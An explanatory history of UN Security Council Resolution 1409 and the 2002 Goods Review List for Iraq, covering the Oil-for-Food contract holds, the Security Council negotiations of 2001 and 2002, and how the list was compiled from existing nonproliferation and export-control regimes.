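# Resolution 1409 and the 2002 Goods Review List for Iraq

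## How Iraq's import contracts were approved before 2002, and what Resolution 1409 changed

The Goods Review List was a technical catalogue of dual-use goods, which are civilian products that can also help to make or use weapons. The UN Security Council adopted it for Iraq on 14 May 2002, in resolution 1409. Iraq was then in its twelfth year under a UN trade embargo and could lawfully import civilian goods only through UN procedures. Before the resolution, any one of the fifteen governments on a Council committee could suspend almost any purchase indefinitely. Afterwards, only products on the list went to the committee, and UN weapons inspectors, rather than diplomats, decided whether a product was on it.

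### The embargo and the Oil-for-Food exception

Four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the UN Security Council imposed a near-total embargo. *Resolution 661 (1990)* required every state to stop its nationals from buying Iraqi goods, and from selling anything to Iraq except medical supplies and, "in humanitarian circumstances", food. The Council also created the 661 Committee, on which every Council member had a seat, to oversee the embargo.

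After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991, the UN Security Council kept the embargo in place, now mainly to force Iraq to disarm. Two paragraphs of its *Resolution 687 (1991)* governed sales to Iraq from then on. Paragraph 24 banned the sale of conventional arms and military equipment of every kind, including spare parts and the means of making them. It also banned the sale of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the technology and training for all of these. Paragraph 20 covered civilian goods. Food now required only a notice to the 661 Committee, while other supplies for "essential civilian needs" required its approval under a "no-objection" procedure, in which an application passed unless a member objected in time.

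None of this helped much while Iraq had no legal way to sell its oil. The Council offered one early on, but Iraq's government refused it, and food shortages followed over the next five years. Both sides eventually accepted the Oil-for-Food programme, under resolution 986 of April 1995. It allowed Iraq to sell oil, at first up to $1 billion worth every 90 days, and spend the proceeds on approved civilian goods. In 1999 the Council removed the ceiling on sales. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* (2002), a briefing for the US Congress, described the programme as a temporary and limited exception to the embargo, which stayed in force throughout.

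The first phase began in December 1996. Iraq's government chose its suppliers and negotiated its contracts, but it had no direct access to its oil revenue. Oil buyers paid into a UN-controlled escrow account, which paid suppliers only after UN agents at the border had confirmed that the goods had arrived. *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, put the oil revenue passing through the account at more than $51 billion for 1997 to 2001. By 2002, 72 per cent of revenue went on goods for Iraqis and 25 per cent on war reparations. The rest covered the UN's own costs, including 0.8 per cent for its weapons inspectors.

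### How one government could stop a contract

A supplier selling water pumps to Iraq, for example, first sent the contract to its government, whose mission in New York submitted it to the UN Office of the Iraq Programme (OIP), which ran Oil-for-Food day to day. UN staff checked the paperwork and the price. If the goods seemed to have a possible weapons use, OIP asked for an assessment from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on nuclear matters, or from the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) on chemical, biological and missile matters. The Council had created UNMOVIC in December 1999 to replace an earlier commission whose inspectors had left Iraq a year before. In early 2002 UNMOVIC's staff still had no access to the country, so they could assess contracts only on paper. Their assessments were advisory, and the 661 Committee made the decision.

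The Committee had adopted its rules for Oil-for-Food contracts in August 1996, and its chairman, Tono Eitel (1996), sent them to the Council in *Letter dated 8 August 1996 from the Chairman*. Members had two business days to object to food or medicine, and seven days to object to anything else. If a member objected to a food or medicine contract, the supplier lost the right to payment from the escrow account but could still ship the goods. For other goods, such as pumps, trucks or generators, the Committee could stop the shipment.

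A contract was approved at the seven-day deadline only if no Committee member objected. A member that wanted more information or time could place a hold, which suspended the contract with no time limit but did not refuse it (the Committee called a refusal a "block"). Under rules in the United Nations' *Iraq Sanctions Committee Approves 'Points of Understanding'* (1997), the Secretariat reserved money for a held contract for only five working days after the objection deadline, then released it to other applications. If the member later lifted the hold, the contract went to the front of the queue for whatever funds had come in.

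A single member government could hold a contract, even if it had doubts about only part of it. A member worried about one product in a shipment of fifty had to hold all fifty.

In practice the member was nearly always the United States. GAO attributed about 90 per cent of holds to Washington, which had some 60 officials in several departments examining proposed sales. Only Britain and Norway, among the other members, also reviewed every contract. GAO's examples from the spring of 2002 show how mixed the held goods were:

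- water supply trucks worth $34 million, on hold until the supplier sent more detail on their composition and how much weight they could bear;
- oil-well equipment worth $9.2 million, which included detonators and explosive charges;
- tyre-making equipment and insecticides worth $1.5 million, which included dual-use chemicals.

At least some of these holds seem reasonable. Detonators were an obvious concern, and a truck with a strong enough chassis could carry military loads as well as water. But suppliers had no published standard for judging in advance whether a truck was too strong. Critics also suspected that some holds were motivated more by diplomacy than by concern about weapons, and Washington did release batches of held contracts while it was negotiating the new list in 2001 and 2002.

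By late June 2002, as the new procedures were starting, holds covered 2,202 applications worth over $5.4 billion, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to paragraphs 7 and 8* (2002). By comparison, GAO reported that the Council had approved contracts worth a little over $23 billion since the programme began. The $5.4 billion counts only the holds in place at that time, since members eventually lifted some holds and other held contracts lapsed. Lifting every hold would still have left some goods unshipped for lack of money, because in April 2002 the contracts already approved exceeded the funds in the escrow account by $1.6 billion.

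### Partial remedies: the 1051 lists and the fast track

The Council had used lists of goods before 2002. Resolution 1051, of March 1996, required Iraq and the states exporting to it to notify the UN of sales of certain dual-use items. The inspectors wrote and kept the lists of these items, known as the "1051 lists", which covered missile equipment, chemicals, disease organisms, toxins and nuclear-related goods. When the Council created UNMOVIC, it asked the commission's head to resume updating the lists (United Nations, 1999).

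Suppliers could use the 1051 lists to see which goods had to be reported to the UN, but a Committee member could still hold a contract for goods that were not on the lists.

The fast-track lists came closer to solving the problem. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1284 (1999)*, which also created UNMOVIC, provided for lists of ordinary humanitarian goods that would bypass the Committee. From March 2000, a contract containing only listed goods required only a notice to the Secretary-General. The Committee had to agree on what went on the lists. By 2002, they included goods for food, health, education, agriculture and sanitation, as well as spare parts for the oil and electricity industries.

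How much did this help? A post from 2000 on the mailing list of the Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq, a British group, estimated that the first lists already covered about half of the programme's contracts by value. The same post doubted that this would make much humanitarian difference, because most of that value was food, which the Committee had seldom found hard to approve. GAO's later accounts bear the doubt out. Of roughly $31 billion in civilian purchases from 1997 to 2001, about $7.9 billion needed no Council review, and two-thirds of that was food. In electricity the exempt share was $12 million out of $2.6 billion. In telecommunications and transport it was zero. (These totals include three years before the fast track existed, so they understate its reach in 2000 and 2001, but the gap between food and power stations is too wide for that to explain.)

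The fast track therefore sped up the simple contracts but did nothing for heavy equipment or for contracts that members had already put on hold. In March 2000, Secretary-General Kofi Annan told the UN Security Council that many of the holds were directly harming the relief programme and the repair of Iraq's infrastructure, and asked for a mechanism to review them.

Exempting goods by name has a more basic problem. A country imports many thousands of civilian products, and someone has to think of each one, describe it and get fifteen governments to agree that it is harmless. Any product they don't exempt still has to go through the slow approval process.

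### The reversal in May 2002

Before Resolution 1409, goods that Iraq bought through the escrow account needed the 661 Committee's approval unless they were on an exempt list. Under the resolution, UN officials approved the goods unless they were on a control list called the Goods Review List or were military goods, which were banned outright. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously. The new system formally began on 30 May, and OIP started registering applications under it on 1 July.

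In practice, the change affected products that no list mentioned. An unlisted pump, for example, used to wait for the Committee, but now it was approved without that wait. Leaving a harmless product off the fast-track lists had only delayed it, whereas leaving a dangerous one off the Goods Review List could lead to its approval. The quality of the technical descriptions therefore mattered far more.

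Resolution 1409 also changed who decided whether a product was dual-use. Committee members had previously judged this by their own standards, but now UNMOVIC and the IAEA decided by comparing the product with a published description. The Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq's *UN Watch* (2002) called this a "potential depoliticisation of holds", with the stress on "potential" because it would depend on whether the inspectors stood by their assessment when a Committee member disagreed. Decisions also now applied to single items. If one product in a shipment was on the list, the supplier could ask to send the rest while the Committee considered that product, which it had to do within set deadlines.

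News reports tended to make the new system sound looser than it was. MEED's *UN simplifies Iraqi sanctions regime* (2002), in a business magazine covering the Middle East, had Iraq importing civilian goods "without obstruction". According to UN News' *Security Council adjusts reviewable list of goods under Iraq oil-for-food programme* (2002), contracts for unlisted goods were "processed directly" through OIP. Both are right that the Committee dropped out. What they play down is that an application still had to get past the inspectors. John Wolf, the US State Department's top nonproliferation official, was explicit about this on the day of the vote, telling the Washington File's *Wolf Discusses Revised Iraq Sanctions* (2002) that UNMOVIC and the IAEA would review all contracts. OIP could treat an item as approved only once they had found that it was not on the list. The one real exception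 came in the autumn, when the Committee let OIP clear nearly 6,000 basic items without sending them to the inspectors. (That list was also known as a "fast track", which invites confusion with the lists of 2000.)

Items that the inspectors found were not on the Goods Review List were approved automatically, according to the glossary of the UN Office of the Iraq Programme. *Suspected WMD-Related Dual-Use Goods and Procurement Transactions*, by the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched Iraq for weapons after the 2003 invasion, wrongly says that dual-use goods not on the list still went to the Committee for approval.

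Military goods stayed under the outright ban in paragraph 24 of resolution 687. The UN Security Council (2001) had left arms and munitions off its draft of the list because the ban left nothing to review. If the inspectors found a banned item in a contract, OIP returned the application to the supplier, who could remove the item or ask the inspectors to look again. The Committee could, however, approve a listed item, which was a civilian product with a possible military use.

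The reform also covered only purchases that Iraq made through the escrow account. Goods paid for in other ways, gifts and samples for trade fairs stayed under the old no-objection procedure, and the inspectors did not review them. In 2002 the Committee handled 8,898 such applications. According to *Letter dated 6 March 2003 from the Chairman*, by its next chairman, Gunter Pleuger (2003), it approved 3,847, held 831 and blocked 4,218. These deals differed in kind from the Oil-for-Food contracts, so the numbers do not allow a clean comparison of the old method with the new one. Still, Annan thought that leaving the technical judgement entirely to members' own experts had caused a considerable number of unnecessary holds and blocks, and he suggested that the Council extend the inspectors' review to these applications.

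| | Before resolution 1409 | After resolution 1409 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the list | Exempts named civilian goods from the 661 Committee | Names the dual-use goods that must go to the 661 Committee |
| Civilian product on no list | Needs Committee approval; any member can place a hold | OIP approves it once the inspectors have checked it |
| Who judges whether a product is dual-use | Committee members, with advice from the inspectors | UNMOVIC and the IAEA |
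| What a member can stop | The whole contract | The listed item |
| Military goods | Banned | Banned |
| Goods paid for outside the escrow account | Committee's no-objection procedure | No change |

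## Negotiating the list in the Security Council, May 2001 to May 2002

The Council took a year to agree on the list. Britain, with US support, proposed it in May 2001 as part of a plan that also included a clampdown on smuggling across Iraq's borders. Several of Iraq's neighbours opposed the clampdown, and Russia rejected the whole plan. By the vote in May 2002, the plan no longer included border controls, the list had changed little since June 2001, and the United States had lifted its holds on at least $1.5 billion worth of contracts.

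### What Washington and London wanted

The embargo was leaking badly by early 2001. *Smart sanctions*, an April 2001 policy paper by Cortright, Millar and Lopez, counted more than eighty flights into Baghdad's reopened airport since August 2000. Syria had reportedly reopened its oil pipeline from Iraq, Jordan had ended the monitoring of Iraq-bound cargo at its port of Aqaba, and Iraq was charging oil buyers a surcharge that bypassed the escrow account. The paper recommended freeing civilian trade and concentrating controls on weapons-related goods and oil money. Under its proposal, only goods on the existing 1051 lists would have needed the 661 Committee's approval.

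Colin Powell, the new US Secretary of State, was already promoting "smart sanctions" along these lines. One of his motives, he told a Senate committee in March 2001, was that Washington was taking the blame for hurting Iraqi children and had to "change the nature of the debate". The Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq's *Iraq sanctions reform* (2002), the fullest account of the negotiations, quotes this testimony and points out that nobody based the reform on an assessment of what Iraqis needed. A list suited Powell's purpose well because, if the UN reviewed only goods with a weapons use, Iraq's government would have to answer for shortages of everything else.

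British officials did the drafting. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's later public investigation of its Iraq policy, they had four aims:

- send civilian goods through fast-track procedures;
- focus the controls on an agreed list of arms and weapons-related goods;
- bring Iraq's illegal oil exports into Oil-for-Food;
- strengthen the monitoring of Iraq's land, sea and air borders.

Even at this stage the British were pressing the Americans not to insist on an "unreasonably long list".

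The draft's ambitious clauses dealt with oil and borders. The Arms Control Association's *UK, Russia Issue Draft Proposals To Revamp Iraqi Sanctions Regime* put Iraq's income from illegal oil exports and surcharges at $2–3 billion a year. Under the draft, neighbouring states could keep buying Iraqi oil, but only through checkpoints with UN monitors. They would pay into new escrow accounts in their own countries, and Iraq could spend the money in each account only on permitted goods from that country. If Iraq cut off a neighbour's oil in retaliation, the main UN escrow account would compensate the neighbour. All other buyers would have to go through approved trading companies.

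Eisenstadt (2001), in *'Re-energizing' UN Sanctions on Iraq*, an analysis for a Washington think tank, pointed out within days that the draft left inspection to Iraq's neighbours, who profited from the smuggling. Jordan's overworked customs officers could not search every truck, yet the draft required no checks by the supplier countries, which could have inspected goods before they left.

### The objections

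Iraq's government rejected the plan. Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz called it "very wicked and malicious", and the ruling party's newspaper warned neighbouring states that compliance would seriously harm their interests. Baghdad also threatened to cut off trade with Jordan and Turkey if they cooperated. It had rational grounds for objecting, since the border clauses would have taken away the income it controlled, and a reformed embargo might have lasted longer than the existing one, which was weakening.

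Iraq's neighbours had a lot to lose. In 1999 Turkey persuaded the Council to remove anti-smuggling clauses from an earlier draft, which offered it no compensation. The 2001 draft did offer compensation, but Turkey's delegate still objected to "new uncalled-for obligations" in a Council debate in June, while Jordan and Syria wanted the sanctions lifted altogether, according to speeches excerpted by the Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq. By then the British had softened the text. In the 20 June version, which the Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq (2001) obtained, the oil arrangements were "to be established in cooperation with" the neighbours.

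Russia had a veto, so its objections mattered most. Sergey Lavrov, its ambassador, complained that the plan tightened the sanctions, lacked Baghdad's consent and gave Iraq no clear way out of the embargo. The United States wanted the list to include export-control items from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of supplier states, and then a further set of its own (discussed in the next section). Lavrov also argued that the American additions were worded so loosely that they could block projects essential to Iraq's energy and industry.

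John Sawers, then foreign policy adviser to Prime Minister Tony Blair, told the Iraq Inquiry that senior Russians had privately said the real reason for their objection was Russia's commercial position in Iraq. The British understood that Baghdad had threatened to cancel all of Russia's contracts if Moscow agreed. Sawers was not a neutral witness, but what Russia accepted later in the year supports his account. Still, Lavrov had a point about the list. Spain, which was not sympathetic to Baghdad, asked for it to be "as short, concise and clear as possible", and Britain had privately asked Washington for much the same.

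### Two extensions in the summer of 2001

The Oil-for-Food phase was due to expire on 4 June, less than a month after the negotiations began. On 1 June the Council passed resolution 1352, which extended the programme by one month instead of the usual six to keep up the pressure for a deal. The resolution also stated the Council's intention to adopt both halves of the British plan, which a UN Security Council (2001) draft of the text gives as a Goods Review List and better controls on oil revenue outside the escrow account. Russia at first opposed so short an extension, but agreed when the United States released $700 million worth of contracts from hold, many of them Russian. Iraq responded to the resolution by halting its UN-authorised oil exports.

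Technical experts from the Council's members began work on 20 June. According to Wagner's *UN Security Council Not Likely To Agree on Iraqi Sanctions*, the permanent members other than Russia disagreed mainly over the contents of the list. China proposed amendments, and France wanted to allow foreign investment in Iraq's oil industry. On 29 June the United States announced that it had agreed on the list with Britain, China and France. Before China agreed, Washington had lifted its holds that week on about $80 million worth of Chinese contracts, the last of them on 28 June, according to a press report in the archive of Global Policy Forum, a group that monitored the UN.

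Only Russia still held out, and it threatened a veto. The United States chose not to force a vote because, according to acting US ambassador James Cunningham, a veto would have stopped the work altogether (Arms Control Association, *Russia Blocks Reform of Iraq Sanctions Regime*, 2001). China, France and Russia had abstained on resolution 1284 in 1999, and observers thought this was one reason Iraq felt free to ignore it. Washington therefore wanted Russia's support, which was harder to secure than an abstention.

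On 3 July the Council passed resolution 1360, a plain five-month extension. It shelved all of the reforms, including those that nobody had opposed.

### Why the border controls went and the list stayed

After the attacks of 11 September, Britain wanted the widest possible coalition against terrorism and was less willing to have a dispute over Iraq. Minutes in the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, 9/11 to early January 2002* show that British officials decided within weeks to drop the border clauses. William Patey, head of the Foreign Office's Middle East department, wrote that the clauses were "mainly window dressing" because they imposed no new legal duties on the neighbours. Dropping them would lose little in practice and weaken the Russian objections, while unanimous support for a Goods Review List was "worth having". A colleague warned that the Pentagon would be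 hard to convince.

Patey was right about the legal position, since resolution 661 already bound every state, but he dismissed the smuggling income too quickly. Without the border clauses, Iraq kept that income and could spend it on goods that no UN reviewer would see. Council diplomats told RFE/RL (2002) that Iraq still depended on the UN programme for at least 80 per cent of its revenue, so the list would cover most of Iraq's spending. But a buyer seeking a listed item had good reason to pay for it from the rest.

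The list could go ahead without the border controls because it required little of the states that had been hardest to persuade. Turkey, Jordan and Syria had to do nothing, suppliers stood to gain faster approvals, and the United States kept its say over the goods that worried it most. The list also still met Powell's aim of shifting the blame for shortages to Baghdad. Enforcing the border controls would have depended on the neighbours giving up a profitable trade, and the Council had neither compensated nor threatened them enough to make them do so.

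### Resolution 1382 and its two readings

Resolution 1382, of 29 November 2001, extended Oil-for-Food by another 180 days and dealt with the list in a single paragraph. The Council noted the "proposed" list and decided that it "will adopt" the list, "subject to any refinements" that members agreed on, for implementation from 30 May 2002. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously in a meeting that lasted three minutes.

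Two UN press releases issued on the same day gave different accounts of the Council's action on the list. United Nations' *Security Council Extends Iraq 'Oil-for-Food' Programme for Six Months* (2001) said the Council had "approved" the list, while the other said it had only taken note of a list still under consideration.

The wording supports either reading, and the difference mattered for bargaining. If the Council had committed itself to the attached list, the list would take effect on 30 May unless members agreed to change it, and the United States could veto any change. If the Council had only promised to agree on a list by then, it still needed another resolution, which Russia could veto. Each government could vote for the text on its own reading. The Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq thought the ambiguity was intentional, which seems likely, though neither side ever tested the wording.

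The list had apparently not changed since July. The version in the UN Security Council's *Draft resolution* (2001) is still dated 29 June 2001, the day the four permanent members other than Russia announced their agreement. A UN official told Wagner, in *Security Council Moves Closer To Adopting Iraqi 'Smart Sanctions'*, that the similarity was evidence that Russia's veto threat had been about trade all along, and credited Russia's change of position to warmer US-Russian relations after September. A US official gave more weight to France and China, claiming that they had backed the list in June knowing that Russia would block it, and that Russia was alone once they supported it in earnest. The two explanations are compatible, and neither has much to do with the list's technical merits.

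### The US-Russian talks

The "refinements" became a negotiation between the United States and Russia. The Russians blamed the slow pace on the number of agencies in Moscow that had to sign off, so the Americans flew there to talk to those agencies directly. When the Russians came to Washington, they brought company officials to meet the US technical experts. This was sensible for discussing product descriptions, but it also brought exporters with a financial stake into the talks.

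Meanwhile the number of holds kept growing. Hoyos (2002) reported in the Financial Times article *US criticised over Iraq relief contracts* that the UN had expressed "grave concern" in January 2002 at an unprecedented surge. The United States was holding about $3 billion worth of contracts in June 2001, and a year later all members together were holding $5.4 billion.

The United States and Russia reached agreement in Moscow at the end of March, after a third round of talks, but they had not settled everything. Baker (2002) reported in *US and Russia*, a Washington Post article, that the Americans still wanted the UN to review cargo and dump trucks because they had evidence that Iraq was converting them into military vehicles. Baker's sources also thought Russia had motives beyond contracts. One Moscow analyst thought Russia hoped its concession might delay or avert an American attack on Iraq.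 Another thought Russia wanted any government the Americans installed in Baghdad to honour Iraq's obligations to it.

The changes to the list itself were small. In an interview with the Washington File, John Wolf, the chief US negotiator, gave the entries on biological growth media, lasers, telecommunications and chemical sprayers as examples of what had changed. The negotiators then turned to the review procedures.

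### Were the released contracts payment for votes?

The agreement in Moscow freed $740 million in Russian contracts, according to Yuri Fedotov of the Russian Foreign Ministry. This release was the largest in a series.

| Date | Contracts released | Position of the supplier's government |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 June 2001 | $700 million, many of them Russian | Russia accepted a one-month extension |
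| Late June 2001 | $80 million, Chinese | China agreed to the list on 29 June |
| January 2002 | $147 million, Russian, with $60 million more to follow | Russia was still negotiating |
| March 2002 | $740 million, Russian | Russia agreed to the list |

Wolf insisted that freezing the Russian contracts had been "apolitical" and necessary to prevent military exports. A diplomat told the Financial Times that the March release was the boldest American move yet "to use the holds to buy political agreement".

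Wolf's account has some merit. Once two governments agree on which goods are dangerous, they have little reason to keep holding contracts for anything else, so a large release in March 2002 was likely even without a bargain. In January, Washington also made the further $60 million wait for paperwork on how the buyer would use the equipment, as a technical review should.

The releases of 2001 are much harder to explain this way. The $700 million came before anyone had agreed on a list, and Russia gave only its consent to a one-month extension in return. The Chinese package included $28 million of mobile telephone equipment from Huawei, a company that the Pentagon had accused of supplying fibre-optic cable for Iraq's air defences. If that concern was serious, it is unclear what had resolved it by the last week of June. In early 2002, according to another press report in the Global Policy Forum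 archive, US officials made clear to Moscow that its contracts would move faster if it endorsed the list. In the same report, a Council diplomat predicted that the Americans would reward the Russians for accepting, and that the Iraqis would probably punish them.

The diplomats were probably right that Washington released holds on contracts in exchange for support for the reform. There is no good evidence that it had placed the holds for that purpose, but because it could block contracts at will, it could also release them whenever that was useful. The reform then removed this power for most goods.

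### The vote of 14 May 2002

The Council adopted resolution 1409 by 15 votes to none, two weeks before the deadline. Syria had opposed the sanctions as a whole in the June 2001 debate, warning of serious consequences for Iraq's unity and the region's stability. It had since become an elected member of the Council, and it stalled in the final days before the vote. But the resolution did not affect Syria's oil trade with Iraq, and Syria voted in favour.

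Wagner (2002) reported in *UN Security Council Overhauls Iraqi Sanctions Regime* that Iraq accepted the new arrangement on 16 May. The same day, Saddam Hussein attacked it on state television as an attempt to hold back the country's scientific and technical development. The Council's agreement on the list's contents did not last long, and it voted to revise the list that December.

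## Building the list from existing export-control lists

The Goods Review List runs to about 300 pages, most of which its drafters copied from lists that governments and inspectors already used. According to the Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq, it combined the inspectors' 1051 lists, the dual-use list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and a shorter set of items missing from both. As a result, inspectors would be looking for many items that nobody had chosen with Iraq in mind.

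James Cunningham of the US mission sent the list to the Council on 3 May 2002, eleven days before the vote, and the UN circulated it as document S/2002/515. The UN calls it a "revised" list because the Council had attached an earlier version to resolution 1382. Suppliers may have had trouble obtaining it. In July, when the new system was already running, the Campaign knew only of an unofficial copy, and the cover of the official English text has a date code for 25 July.

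### Five sections and their sources

The UN Security Council's *Goods review list* (2002) has five sections and an index.

| Section | Pages | Immediate source | Earlier regime behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Chemical | 18 | 1051 lists | Chemical Weapons Convention, Australia Group |
| B. Biological | 9 | 1051 lists | Australia Group |
| C. Missile | 24 | 1051 lists | Missile Technology Control Regime |
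| D. Nuclear | 90 | 1051 lists | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
| E. Conventional | 160 | Wassenaar dual-use list, with additions | Wassenaar Arrangement |

Sections A to D come to 141 pages, so adding the conventional section roughly doubled the length. That fits the Campaign's estimate that the new list was about twice as long as the 1051 lists. (The Campaign's own count was 480 pages, but it was counting the unofficial copy.)

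The first four sections still contain wording written for their earlier purpose. The chemical and missile sections describe their goods as subject to notification, as under resolution 1051, and a note in the biological section calls certain vaccines "notifiable". The introduction to the nuclear section still calls the text "Annex 3", its name in the IAEA's 1991 plan for monitoring Iraq. It also mentions that the Council had wanted the annex updated by 5 June 2001, and presents the section as that update.

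The inspectors had adapted these lists from the rules of several groups of exporting countries and from one treaty.

The nuclear section is the easiest to trace. Two footnotes cite INFCIRC/254, the IAEA document that contains the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members are countries that export nuclear technology. Part 1 of the guidelines covers equipment made specially for nuclear work and Part 2 covers dual-use goods, and the Iraq list makes the same distinction. The list also keeps small exemptions from the guidelines. For example, its beryllium entry excludes emeralds and aquamarines, which contain beryllium, although this exemption is useful to countries that trade in gems and can hardly have mattered for Iraq.

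The missile section follows the annex of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of governments that has restricted missile exports since 1987. The regime focuses mainly on missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Iraq was not allowed any with a range above 150 kilometres, and shorter-range missiles can be built with smaller and cruder parts, so the inspectors needed stricter thresholds. The regime's controls on servo valves, which regulate the flow of rocket fuel, start at 24 litres a minute and a pressure of 7,000 kilopascals. The Iraq list bans valves of that size and puts smaller ones under review, down to 5 litres a minute at 4,000 kilopascals. It also bans fuel pumps from the regime's threshold of 8,000 revolutions a minute and puts slower ones under review, down to 6,000. The regime covers gyroscopes that drift by less than half a degree an hour, and the inspectors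 simply raised that limit to five degrees.

Much of the chemical section comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans these weapons and sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules. The first six entries on the list of normally prohibited chemicals match the first six in the treaty's Schedule 1, in the same order and nearly the same words. The list of reviewable chemicals begins with entries from Schedules 2 and 3. Where the two texts differ, the Iraq list tends to be stricter. The treaty exempts fonofos, a farm insecticide, by name, but the Iraq list gives it as an example of a chemical that needs review.

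Most of the remaining chemicals, and the equipment for processing them, match the lists of the Australia Group. Australia and other mostly Western governments founded the group in 1985 to coordinate their export controls after Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. The Group controls corrosion-resistant reactors with volumes from 0.1 to 20 cubic metres, while the Iraq list covers those from 0.05 to 20 cubic metres. The Iraq list also lowers the threshold for fermenters, which are tanks for growing microorganisms, from 100 litres to 50. Its list of organisms is broader than the Group's and includes camelpox and rotaviruses, which Iraq had admitted to studying.

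### The two lists of chemicals

Section A sorts chemicals into List A, with 51 entries, and List B, with 20. Only List A is really a review list. It covers chemicals that can be used to make weapons but also have lawful uses, such as phosphorus trichloride, hydrogen cyanide, sodium fluoride and triethanolamine. Iraq could buy these if the application passed review.

List B covers chemicals with "little or no use except as chemical warfare agents", chemicals with no real use except in making those agents, and chemicals that Iraq had already used as essential ingredients. It includes sarin, VX and the mustard agents. The Council normally prohibited these chemicals and allowed exceptions only through a special procedure in the inspectors' 1991 monitoring plan.

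The word "normally" was needed because some of the chemicals have civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient in some inks and dyes as well as a starting material for mustard agent. One of the nitrogen mustards is an old cancer drug. The drafters put thiodiglycol on List B because of Iraq's history, although the Convention places it only in Schedule 2, which allows for legitimate industrial use.

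The lists also treat mixtures differently. A product containing any amount of a List B chemical is prohibited. A mixture containing a List A chemical is exempt from review if that is its only listed chemical and makes up less than 10 per cent of its weight. A cleaning product with 5 per cent triethanolamine would therefore be exempt, but one with two List A chemicals at 1 per cent each would need review. The calculation excludes solvents, so a supplier could not get a chemical below 10 per cent by dissolving it in water.

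Other parts of the document besides List B also mix bans with reviews. The nuclear section uses an asterisk and shading to mark items banned outright, and the missile section adds notes, such as those on valves and pumps. A supplier who found a product on the Goods Review List still had to work out whether the UN would review it or refuse it.

### How one entry works

Entry C.10.4.4 in the chemical section is a single line, "Corrosion resistant valves with a smallest inner diameter of 12.5 mm or more". A reviewer has to answer four questions to apply it.

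1. **Is the product a valve?** The entry does not restrict the type or the intended use, and there is no minimum quantity. One spare valve counts.
2. **Is it corrosion-resistant?** A footnote defines this by material. Every surface that touches the chemical must be made of one of eleven kinds of material, among them glass, ceramics, titanium, tantalum, graphite, silver, fluoropolymers such as Teflon, and alloys with a lot of nickel. The reason is that many of the chemicals used to make nerve agents quickly ruin ordinary steel.
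3. **Is it large enough?** The reviewer measures the valve at its narrowest point, and 12.5 millimetres is about half an inch.
4. **Does an exemption apply?** This entry has none. Others nearby do: the one for gas detectors leaves out household smoke detectors, and the one for protective clothing and breathing gear leaves out fire-fighting equipment.

Four hypothetical valves show how much depends on the second question.

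| Valve | Covered by the entry? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 50 mm, lined throughout with Teflon | Yes | Teflon is a fluoropolymer |
| 50 mm, ordinary stainless steel | No | The steel has too little nickel |
| 50 mm, steel inside with Teflon seals | No | Some of the surfaces touching the chemical are steel |
| 10 mm, titanium | No | Too narrow |

The first three could look identical from the outside. A contract that listed only "50 mm valves, quantity 200" would not have given a reviewer enough information, and the supplier would have had to provide the manufacturer's specification.

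The entry also covers a lot of harmless goods. Water treatment plants use corrosion-resistant valves to handle chlorine. Chlorine is on neither chemical list, so Iraq could buy the gas more easily than a Teflon-lined valve to control it. The drafters could have exempted valves for waterworks, but they would have had to rely on Iraq's word about where the valves were going, and a valve is easy to unbolt and move.

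Eleven of the fourteen equipment entries in Section A rely on the same footnote, including those for reactors, pumps, pipes and tanks. This saves space and keeps the entries consistent, but any mistake in the footnote affects them all. It contains at least one mistake, giving "Monel 10" and "Monel 11" as examples of titanium alloys, although Monel is a family of nickel-copper alloys. The mistake does no harm because alloys with more than 40 per cent nickel are also on the list of materials.

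Some thresholds do not measure what the product can do. The entry for powdered growth media, the nutrients that bacteria feed on, applies to packages of 5 kilograms or more. Read literally, it does not cover an order of a thousand 4-kilogram tubs. Package size is presumably a proxy for the type of customer, since hospital laboratories buy small packs, but a buyer who knew the rule could avoid it by ordering smaller packages.

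### What the drafters copied from Wassenaar

The conventional section, Section E, is the easiest to trace to its source. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (December 2000) has nine dual-use categories, from advanced materials through electronics and computers to propulsion. Section E has the same nine in the same order. It also keeps Wassenaar's division of each category into equipment, production and test equipment, materials, software and technology, along with most of the entry numbers and long passages of the text. The drafters left out only the munitions list.

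Throughout the list, the drafters replaced the language of control with the language of review. An exemption that begins "does not control" in the Wassenaar text begins "does not require review of" in the Iraq list, and "controlled by" an entry became "for which review is required by" it. They missed a few instances, including an entry on plastics that still refers to materials "controlled by" another entry. Two entries on metal alloys, which in the Wassenaar text require manufacture in "a controlled environment", now have "an controlled environment", probably because someone used search-and-replace on the word "controlled" and then put it back by hand. The notes under entry 1.C.14, on plutonium and neptunium, still refer to 1.C.12, evidently because the drafters forgot to renumber them after inserting two new entries on small explosive charges ahead of it.

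These slips are harmless, but they show that the drafters started from the Wassenaar text, adapted it quickly and then made substantive changes in selected places.

### What they tightened

| Product | Wassenaar list, December 2000 | Goods Review List, May 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Optical fibre | Fibre over 500 m long that passes a strength test; cable for underwater use | All cable over 5 m long, plus optical terminals and amplifiers |
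| Chip-making equipment | Lithography machines that print features of 0.5 micrometres or less, or use light below 350 nanometres | The same machines, plus equipment and materials for chips with a minimum feature size of 1.0 micrometre |
| Encryption | Keys over 56 bits for symmetric methods | Any key length |
| Signal analysers | Frequencies above 31 GHz | Frequencies from 4 GHz |

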